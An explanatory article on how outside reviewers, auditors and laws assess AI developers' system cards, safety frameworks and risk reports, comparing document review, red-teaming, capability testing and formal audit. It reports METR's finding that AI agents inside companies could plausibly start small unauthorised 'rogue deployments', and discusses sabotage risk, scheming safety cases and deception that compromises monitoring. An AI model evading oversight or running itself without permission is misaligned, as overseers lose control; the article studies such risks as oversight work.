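# How outside reviewers assess AI developers' safety documentation and model cards

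## The documents developers publish and the claims they make

Companies that build advanced AI models publish documents describing what a model can do, how the company tested it and why the company considers it safe enough to use. An external review is an outsider's published assessment of whether such a document supports its conclusions. Reviewers include research organisations, government institutes and academics, who work from the document and any further evidence the developer agrees to share. Most published reviews date from 2025 and 2026. They deal mainly with severe dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, carries out cyberattacks or escapes its developer's control.

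The oldest of these documents is the model card, a short statement of what a model is, how its makers tested it, and its intended uses and limits. Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors, most of them at Google, proposed it in 2019 in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Developers were passing trained models to other people without reporting how well the models worked for different groups, and the paper suggested including a page or two of standard information with each model. One of its two sample cards covered a detector of smiling faces and gave error rates by gender and age. Cards like this describe a model but do not argue that it is safe.

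A system card is a longer document than a model card. It reports the safety tests, safeguards and remaining risks of a model as deployed, together with the filters and monitoring around it. The developer writes it and normally publishes it on release day. OpenAI issued one with GPT-4 in March 2023, and some are now more than two hundred pages long. Companies use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely (Google calls its release documents model cards), so a reviewer should use a document's contents to tell which kind it is.

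A safety framework is a policy in which a developer states which capabilities it watches for in future models and what it will do when they appear. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it will need stronger safeguards. Anthropic released an early example, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), and the policy had reached its eighth version by May 2026.

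Version 3.0 of that policy, which took effect in February 2026, added regular risk reports. A risk report is a developer's reasoned assessment of how much risk its models pose, given their capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic's reports are to cover all the models it has deployed, while a system card covers one release. A safety case is more formal than a risk report. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where an operator typically submits one to a regulator before starting work. AI developers have used the method more often than they have published a complete safety case.

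### From a test to a public claim

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 shows how a test result becomes a published claim. Anthropic's framework at the time included a threshold for one dangerous ability, AI research. A model would cross this threshold, named AI R&D-4, once it could fully automate entry-level AI research work.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on research and engineering tasks scored by computer, and surveyed its own staff. According to the system card, the model had reached the ceiling of most of these tests, so they could no longer rule out the ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey. None of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools around it. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold.

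On its public policy page, Anthropic reduces this evidence to a single determination and gives no score. It did add that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to produce an affirmative case, a document identifying the most immediate risks from models that pursue misaligned goals (goals their developer did not intend) and explaining how the company had mitigated them. Anthropic judged that this requirement did not apply. But when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. On 10 February it published the external version of the report for Opus 4.6, in which it judged the remaining risk to be very low but not negligible. Customers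 already had the model by then, so the public could read the full argument about remaining risk only after Anthropic had decided to release the model.

A reader who sees only the determination cannot tell that it rests largely on the opinion of 16 company employees. It could still be right, because these employees do the work in question and may well judge the model better than a test on which it already gets the top score. But a reviewer would check a staff survey differently from a score, by asking who answered, what the exact question was and whether anyone changed an answer afterwards.

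### Five kinds of claim

A long system card contains hundreds of statements, which can be flawed in different ways. Most are descriptions of training, test results, claims that a capability is absent, claims that safeguards work, or overall judgements of risk.

Claims about training cover the data, methods, dates and amount of computing. They are false if the developer's records contradict them, but their accuracy can also depend on definitions. California law, for example, counts the computing used for the original training run together with any used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training that adjust the model. A developer that reported only the original run could understate the total and wrongly place its model below a legal threshold.

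A test result is a statement that a particular model got a particular score under particular conditions. It is false if the developer miscounted, tested a different version from the one it released, or ran the test differently from how it described. Even an accurate result can mislead by understating what the model can do. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. Its testers had left out techniques such as best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts, and chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning before it answers. The company thought the scores were unlikely to fall far short of what the model could do, and said it had begun tracking such gaps.

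A low test score does not prove that a model lacks a capability, and one credible demonstration by anyone disproves the claim. A developer making such a claim is saying that *P*, the best performance anyone could get from the model, is below a threshold *T*. Its test shows only that *O*, the performance it observed, is below *T*, and *P* may be higher than *O*. The developer therefore also needs evidence that *P* exceeds *O* by no more than some margin *m*, and *O* + *m* must still be below *T*. Such margins are hard to establish. Anthropic's first framework called for a buffer to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but in 2024 the company acknowledged that its techniques could not confidently predict such a buffer and that it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions" instead.

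Whether a claim that a model has not reached a capability threshold is true can also depend on how the threshold is worded. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it described one threshold as AI compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities advance or the productivity of researchers, and in April the company specified that it meant the rate of advance. Opus 4.6 was released under version 2.2, before either change, so a reviewer of that release has to use the older text.

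A claim that safeguards work is false if someone can reliably get past them with the effort and resources a real attacker would commit. In October 2024 Anthropic described four planned layers of protection against misuse: access controls, classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers), slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to newly discovered ways around the other layers. An attack disproves the claim for the whole system only if it gets through the combined layers before the company fixes the weakness. The claim also fails if a safeguard is not running where the document implies it is. Anthropic planned to adjust its safeguards for vetted partners in certain cases, such as safety testing, so a statement that is true of the public product may not be true for every customer. The 2024 text was explicitly a non-binding description of plans, so it is not evidence that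 the layers existed or worked.

An overall judgement of risk, such as "very low but not negligible", is the hardest kind of claim to refute, because neither a single accident nor a year without one proves whether the probability was high or low. A reviewer can still show that the judgement lacks support. It may omit a route to harm, or depend on a load-bearing claim (one that the document's conclusion cannot stand without) that turns out to be false. The wording may also be too vague to test. If a developer does not state what probabilities "very low" covers, or which harm and period it refers to, two readers can both accept the judgement while their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred.

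### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the law requires developers to write some of these documents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, which it defines as broad general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the California text, as the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) shows. The European Union's AI Act instead directs most documentation to officials, and a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, adds detail for the most capable models.

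| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in December 2026 | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Public documents | Safety framework; transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | The same, with the framework "in detail" | Summary of training content; under the code, summaries of the framework and model report where needed to assess or mitigate risk |
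| Documents for officials | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | The same | Technical documentation on request; under the code, the full framework and model report |
| Misleading statements | Banned on catastrophic risk and on compliance with the framework | The same | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

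The two American laws require every developer of a frontier model to publish a transparency report, but what it must contain depends on the developer's size. Smaller firms need to include only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A developer can meet the requirement by including this information in a system card or model card.

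Neither statute requires a developer to publish the test data behind its summary or the reasoning that connects a result to a conclusion. Both cover only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain listed kinds. The ban on false statements does not cover statements about lesser harms, though other consumer law may.

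The ban on misleading statements also exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances". Smaller frontier developers must also avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but California's penalty clause names only large developers, as does New York's, in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026). The clauses are strong in one respect, because a large developer commits a violation if it fails to comply with its own published framework. Promises in safety frameworks were once voluntary, and a large developer can now be fined for breaking them, although $1 million is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company subject to the penalty.

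Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the unit, announced on 17 November, will lead enforcement of New York's law. The law firm advises companies to make sure their public claims about AI match their documented practices. Illinois will have a similar law from the start of 2027, with independent audits as well, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

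Congress may yet change the state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would bar new substantive state obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed that more protective state laws should remain in force. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that there was still no comprehensive federal statute at the start of December.

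### Why outsiders review

Developers have an interest in what their safety documents conclude, because they earn money from releasing models and the documents usually support releases they want to make. They also set the thresholds, choose the tests, decide how hard to push the model in them and interpret the results. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its framework, including finishing evaluations three days late and leaving out some elicitation techniques. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, but it also made the judgment that every lapse posed minimal risk, and readers had little beyond its word to go on.

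The developer also holds most of the evidence, including the training records, the full test transcripts and the internal versions of its reports. Under the state laws, much of this stays out of public view. Developers send officials confidential summaries of risk from internal use, and they may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

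Developers know their models better than anyone else, and they have reasons to be truthful, including legal penalties and employees whom California law protects if they report a serious danger. These reasons deter outright falsehood much better than they prevent uneven disclosure or honest mistakes in reasoning. The California Legislature found in 2025 that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. A company can also describe its tests accurately, believe its conclusion and obey the law, yet still claim more than the tests support. To catch that, someone with no stake in the release has to read the argument and ask for the evidence behind it.

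## How document review differs from red-teaming and formal audit

An external review starts from something the developer has written. Outsiders also examine AI models in ways that need no safety document, or that treat it as one source among many. The names for these activities overlap. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the American advocacy group the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), uses "third-party assessment" to cover every way in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify an AI system. When a company announces that outsiders have checked its model, readers need to know which activity took place, because finding no problems means something different in each.

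Red-teaming means attacking a system, or its safeguards, to find failures. Independent capability testing measures what a model can do in a particular area, such as cyberattacks or biology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this work as structured tests followed by analysis of the results. In an independent risk assessment, an outside assessor gathers evidence and makes their own case about how much risk a model or company poses. A formal audit is an independent examination that ends in an opinion on whether an organisation meets stated criteria.

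| Activity | What the outsider examines | Access needed | Criteria | Output | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External review | The developer's safety document and the evidence behind it | The document, plus whatever else the developer shares | Whether the evidence supports the conclusions | A published critique | The reviewer found no serious flaw in the argument |
| Red-teaming | The running system and its safeguards | Use of the system, sometimes with some safeguards off | A goal for the attack | A list of attacks that worked | This team could not break the system in the time it had |
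| Independent capability testing | The model's performance on set tasks | The model, ideally without safeguards | Scoring rules, often with a threshold | Scores and an interpretation | The model did not show the ability under these conditions |
| Independent risk assessment | The routes from a model's abilities to harm, often across a whole company | Internal models, records and staff | The assessor's own judgement of what matters | The assessor's own argument about risk | The assessor judges the risk low, on the evidence it could get |
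| Formal audit | Compliance with a law, standard or policy | Enough records, systems and staff to support an opinion | Fixed in advance and open to readers | A formal opinion | The organisation met the criteria in all important respects |

One organisation can do more than one of document review, red-teaming and formal audit, and one activity can supply evidence for another. For example, an external reviewer may rely on a red team's findings, and an auditor may commission an attack on the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, recommends that auditors use such attacks. It bases this on penetration testing, in which hired experts break into computer systems and often find combinations of small weaknesses that a checklist would miss.

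### One claim, examined in five ways

Suppose a system card states that "our safeguards block misuse" and reports, as evidence, that the developer's filters stopped 990 of 1,000 harmful test requests. (The figures are invented.)

An external reviewer would ask what counts as misuse, who wrote the requests, whether customers get the same filters as the testers did, and whether a 1% failure rate supports the claim that the filters "block" misuse. If every new attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure and the developer may ban them, but the calculation shows that the score is weak support for the claim, and the reviewer can do it without access to the model. The reviewer would miss an attack that nobody has tried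 yet and, without access to the test records, a miscounted score.

A red team would ignore the 990 and look for a way past the safeguards. One reliable method would refute the claim as worded. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence for the claim, because a more skilled team, or the same team with another month, might succeed. A red team also tends to learn little about what it was not asked to attack, such as a version of the model that a vetted partner uses without filters.

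Capability testers would measure what the model can do without its filters. Each of the ten failures would matter a great deal if the model could give an attacker expert help, but hardly at all if it could give no useful help. These testers need a version of the model without safeguards, and their scores don't measure how well the filters work.

An independent risk assessor would consider every route to misuse, including those the system card does not mention. For example, a thief who copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could run it without filters. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may defend its public product well while protecting its weights badly. The assessor could therefore accept that the filters work and still judge the risk to be high. But the assessor has so much to cover that they are unlikely to test any one safeguard as hard as a red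 team would. They also depend on what the company agrees to show.

A formal auditor could not give an opinion on the claim until someone had turned it into criteria. For example, the developer's policy might state that filters screen all public traffic and that staff fix any reported weakness within seven days. The auditor would then sample the logs and repair records to check whether the developer did both. A developer with poor filters would pass this audit as long as it kept them switched on and fixed reported weaknesses on time.

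### What makes an audit formal

Formal audit takes its rules from accounting. For subjects other than past financial statements, such as data security controls, the main international standard is ISAE 3000, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. The standard uses the term "assurance engagement" for this work and reserves "audit" for financial statements.

Before accepting a formal audit, the practitioner (usually an accountant) must confirm that the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and that they will be available to readers of the conclusion. If no suitable criteria exist, the practitioner should refuse the engagement unless the law compels it. An external reviewer has no such rule and can start with a document's claims, working out during the review what would count as adequate support.

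The evidence must be sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. Written statements from managers count as evidence but cannot support a conclusion on their own. Practitioners must be independent of the organisation and treat what it tells them with professional scepticism. If they cannot get enough evidence, they must qualify their conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw.

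ISAE 3000 allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner collects enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, which gives high confidence but not a guarantee. The practitioner then states the conclusion positively, for example, "In our opinion, the developer complied with its framework in all material respects." For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a greater risk of being wrong and states the conclusion negatively, for example, "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the developer did not comply."

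Limited assurance covers a wide range of effort, from a little more than trivial to just short of what reasonable assurance requires. Two reports with the same wording can therefore rest on very different amounts of work, and a reader must check the list of procedures to tell them apart. Accountants also call a limited assurance engagement on financial statements a "review", but an external review of a safety document has no fixed criteria and no standard form of conclusion.

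### The frontier AI auditing proposal

The January 2026 proposal would adapt these ideas to AI companies. Its 48 authors come from universities, research institutes and testing organisations, and the paper states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. It defines frontier AI auditing as verifying specific claims by the developer, such as how much computing it used in training, and evaluating the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on secure access to non-public information. Verification overlaps with external review, while evaluation is closer to formal audit as accountants understand it.

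Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because an auditor who looked only at the main product could correctly find it well controlled and miss an internal model with wider permissions and weaker safeguards. A finding can also go out of date quickly, because a company can change a filter setting or give a model a new tool without changing the model itself. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose attaching conditions to each finding and withdrawing the finding if those conditions no longer hold.

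The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. At each higher level the auditor takes less on trust.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor sees | What could still go undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, through an interface that lets the auditor switch some filters off; written statements from the company; some internal information | Abilities that only skilled elicitation would reveal; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
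| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant internal communications, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion; tampered hardware |
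| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and unannounced inspections by separate teams | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs some private tests and a limited red-team exercise but takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor starts to check those statements directly, including by repeating a sample of the company's own evaluations, confirming that the model on sale is the one being examined, and comparing written release procedures with what staff did. Audits at these two levels can catch mistakes and negligence but are unlikely to expose fraud. An AAL-3 audit should reveal most concealment. An AAL-4 audit should remain reliable even if a company with large resources is determined to cheat, an aim that comes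 from the verification of arms control treaties.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They describe the cost figures as loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

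AAL-1 shares the label "limited assurance" with ISAE 3000, but the two are not equivalent. According to the proposal itself, an AAL-1 engagement would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. AAL-1 also relies heavily on company statements, which would be hard to reconcile with ISAE 3000's rules on evidence. The proposal has no level called "reasonable assurance", the higher level under ISAE 3000, so reporting an AAL-2 audit does not mean a company has met that standard.

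### METR's reviews and its own risk report

Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, among the first AAL-1 audits. (Three of the paper's authors work at METR.) METR reviewed an Anthropic sabotage risk report that predates the one on Opus 4.6. This was an external review in the sense used here, because Anthropic wrote the argument and METR judged it. METR has since reviewed other company assessments, including one by Anthropic on the risks from automated research and development.

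For its Frontier Risk Report, an independent risk assessment published in May 2026, METR gathered evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote the argument itself. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used these models in their own work. METR also ran benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks. It collected cases of misbehaviour by AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) from public documents, private company reports and its own tests.

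METR examined whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its reassuring findings may not apply to later models.

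METR assessed companies rather than individual models, as it had planned in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). A company-wide assessment can cover models the public never sees, which a system card for a single release may leave out. For misalignment risks, METR considers regular company-wide assessments much more promising than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. It also calls the Frontier Risk Report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date, but this is its opinion of its own work, given in an update for supporters.

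A reviewer who starts from the developer's document may overlook a danger that the document omits. METR avoided that problem in the Frontier Risk Report by choosing its own questions, but it also decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence without fixed criteria. The resulting report argues for its conclusions about safety, as companies' own safety documents do, and outside reviewers could assess it too.

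In the same four months, METR also published a pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that evaluation is closest to independent capability testing. The statement "METR assessed the model" could therefore refer to any of three activities.

### Audits that laws and agreements call for

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, Senate Bill 315, in July 2026. Large developers, defined by the same revenue test as in California and New York, must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect, and the penalties match New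 York's.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move away from relying only on what developers write about themselves. But according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the audit tests whether the developer complies with its own safety framework. If that is right, a developer that promises little will find the audit easier to pass than one that promises a lot. Carahsoft also says that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and that a redacted report must appear within 30 days.

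Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate AI auditors in California but do not require companies to have an audit to do business there. Senate Bill 813 creates a voluntary state credential for "independent verification organizations", and Assembly Bill 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in the state to register from January 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that having an audit may still reduce a company's legal liability. An executive order of 18 September moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

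Assembly Bill 1405 bars auditors from checking their own earlier work and from assigning anyone who had material responsibility for the subject at the audited company during the previous 12 months. It covers audits that assess internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law. A review of the reasoning in a risk report would probably not meet that definition. A review of whether a large developer had followed its published framework might, because California law already requires the developer to follow it.

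The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies committed to technical controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the process. The auditor or evaluator is to assess whether the controls and monitoring "operate as intended", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company decides what it intends, so it also sets the standard for the assessment. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is loose enough that a company could perhaps satisfy it with testing that accountants would not consider an audit.

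Auditors lack criteria for the most important question, which is how strong the safeguards must be for a model with a given dangerous ability. They can compare a developer's conduct with a statute or with the developer's own framework. They can also use ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI, but it does not answer that question. The White House accord does not answer it either. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord specifies no single testing method and leaves the companies to establish standards at regular meetings. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that in August the White House reviewed a model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not release it publicly. Outsiders therefore cannot use that framework to judge a company.

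### Whether it is too early to audit

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, an industry association, opposed the California bills because the state was creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. The association said this could leave companies facing inconsistent rules. CDT supports outside assessment in principle but raises a more basic objection. It calls the assessment of AI systems an open technical and policy challenge because tests often fail to measure what their designers want and experts agree little about the main risks. ISAE 3000 lends this objection some support because it requires practitioners to refuse work for which no suitable criteria exist.

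A weak audit can also mislead people. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Financial auditors have long faced what Brundage and colleagues call an "expectations gap", in which the public believes an audit rules out fraud when auditors promise much less. Readers could similarly take an auditor's opinion that an AI company followed its procedures as proof that its model is safe.

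Supporters reply that the alternative is to let companies judge themselves. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote Assembly Bill 1405, said industry cannot "simply grade its own homework", as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported. Brundage and colleagues add that many industries accepted strict outside checks only after a disaster. The United States, for example, began requiring approval of medicines before sale after a drug called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Brundage and colleagues also argue that early practice can shape later standards, and they propose stated assurance levels partly so that nobody mistakes a brief audit for a thorough one.

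Developers, governments and auditors have not agreed on what "safe enough" requires, which is a strong objection to an audit that claims to show a model is safe enough. It is a much weaker objection to an audit of facts. An auditor can already check whether a company ran a test as it described, whether it released the model it had tested, and whether managers followed their own release rules. The answers are in company records, which external reviewers often cannot see. Whether the release rules were demanding enough is still debatable, and external reviewers can address that question without waiting for a standard.

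No American state requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit before January 2028. Until then, anyone who wants to know whether a developer kept its promises must rely on voluntary audits, government investigations, or records the developer agrees to show an external reviewer.

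## How sceptical a reviewer should be

An external reviewer works mostly from evidence that the developer produced, selected and described. A reviewer who believes all of it adds nothing to the developer's own conclusion, but rejecting all of it leaves little to review. Doubt and trust come in degrees, as the British audit regulator, the FRC, points out, and extreme scepticism is impractical because it can lead a reviewer to refuse to judge anything. Auditors, safety engineers and reviewers who work closely with developers disagree about how much doubt is useful and where to direct it.

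### The auditor's questioning mind

Financial auditors call their attitude professional scepticism. IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, which sets out their general duties, defines it as a questioning mind, alertness to signs of error or fraud, and a critical assessment of evidence. The US audit regulator's general standard, PCAOB *AS 1000* (2024), is more explicit about trust, and its definition of scepticism includes "not assuming that management is honest or dishonest". It also requires auditors to weigh evidence that contradicts management as well as evidence that supports it, and to consider management's possible bias as well as their own.

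Under the international standard, auditors may remember that managers have been honest in the past, but they may not accept weak evidence because of it. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *1041 Applying Professional Skepticism* quotes a nearly identical rule for assurance work on subjects other than financial statements. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) has since revised its fraud standard for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) explains that the board removed a reference to auditors' past experience of managers' honesty so that auditors would approach each audit with a "fresh pair of eyes". A reviewer who found a developer's last system card accurate should likewise check the next one in full.

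The same guidance tells auditors to look at managers' judgements together, because judgements that are reasonable individually may still show bias as a group. It also says that the risk of bias grows with uncertainty, complexity and subjectivity, all of which are common in risk reports. Suppose a risk report depends on ten close judgement calls, each equally likely to go either way if the developer is unbiased. If the calls are independent, all ten will favour release in only one of every 1,024 reports on average. A reviewer who finds that all ten favour release has reason to suspect bias, even if they can't fault any single judgement.

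Auditors stay neutral about whether managers are honest but watch for bias, which can affect honest people too. Reviewers can point to this practice if critics object that neutrality is too generous to a company that profits from its own conclusion.

IFAC bases its standard on the premise that managers have agreed to give the auditor all relevant information and unrestricted access to staff. External reviewers have no such guarantee, so they may have the same doubts as an auditor but be unable to resolve them.

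### Trying to show that the system is unsafe

Safety engineers also have reason to distrust a document written to prove a system safe. Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor and a leading critic of safety cases, observes in *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that one can always argue that something is safe. She warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. She proposes looking for the ways a system could cause harm and then designing them out, an approach she developed at length in her 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*.

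*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) does not reject safety cases, but it agrees with one critic of the method that a good safety case must also examine why a system may be unsafe. It compares her criticisms with those of Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for decades.

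*Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the software company BlackBerry QNX asks its engineers to argue that a system is unsafe and record every doubt, then tries to eliminate the doubts one by one. Each doubt, called a defeater, is a specific reason to reject a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. The company was describing its own method, so its praise for the results is weak evidence that the method works. But the method addresses a real problem, confirmation bias. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have shown that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

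One worry is that reviewers who set out to find danger will always find it, which is the same bias in reverse. Readers learn nothing about a document from a reviewer who would condemn any document. Defenders of the approach can answer that it guides where a reviewer looks without settling the verdict. The reviewer must state each doubt specifically enough for the developer to answer it, and drop any that the developer answers.

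In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson disputes the criticism of safety cases in Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Wilkinson is a consultant who had worked for Britain's offshore safety regulator and helped design Australia's, so he was defending a system he had helped to build. He accepts that confirmation bias matters, and says this is why both countries rely on a regulator to challenge each safety case rigorously. He found no support for Leveson's statement that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. He also cites a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that Britain's rules had improved the identification of hazards, though he concedes that rigorous studies of the system are rare. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases because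 they rest on false premises, but call the risk of confirmation bias credible.

Wilkinson's answer depends on a regulator that can refuse permission to operate. California and New York do not require anyone to approve a frontier model's safety document before release. An external reviewer can challenge the document but cannot stop the release, and there may be no later check to catch what the reviewer missed. Reviewers therefore have good reason to look for danger themselves, even when the developer's document appears balanced.

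### Improving the document together

In a cooperative review, the reviewer reads drafts, asks questions and suggests further tests, and the developer revises the document before publishing it. Supporters of this approach want better release decisions, and a flaw that the developer fixes before release does less harm than one that a critic exposes afterwards. Cooperation also gives reviewers information they could not otherwise get. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test or whether the developer softened or withheld negative findings. Supporters also fear that if critics are harshest on the companies that disclose the most, other companies will disclose less.

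Reviews differ in how much contact reviewers have with the developer. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. METR worked more closely with Anthropic when reviewing its reports.

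Reviewers who work closely with a developer can lose their independence. A reviewer who suggested half the arguments in a document has a stake in their success, and one who wants access to the next model has a reason to go easy on the developer. Readers may see only the corrected version and never learn how weak the draft was. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence conclusions. Reviewers can also publish the changes they asked for and say which ones the developer refused.

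A reviewer can combine these attitudes because they apply to different things. The reviewer can cooperate with the developer to get the facts right, make no assumption about its staff's honesty, and still attack the argument as hard as possible.

### Who must prove what

The developer should bear the burden of proof. In the offshore industry, Wilkinson explains, the company legally responsible for a facility chooses the contents and arguments of its safety case, which the regulator then examines. The reasons for this arrangement also apply to AI. The developer makes the claim, earns the money and holds most of the evidence, while much of the harm would fall on people who had no say in the release.

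A reviewer only needs to show that a claim the safety argument depends on lacks support, not that the model is dangerous. The reviewer should then conclude that the developer has not shown the model to be safe, though the model may still be harmless. The developer must also state what it is claiming. Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* says the company is responsible for specifying what scale of harm it meant.

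A reviewer has less to prove than the developer, but needs to give a specific reason for doubt. For example, if the testers used a weaker version of the model than the one on sale, the reviewer can point this out and the developer has to answer. It isn't enough to object that the developer has not proved its case beyond all doubt, because that objection would apply to any document.

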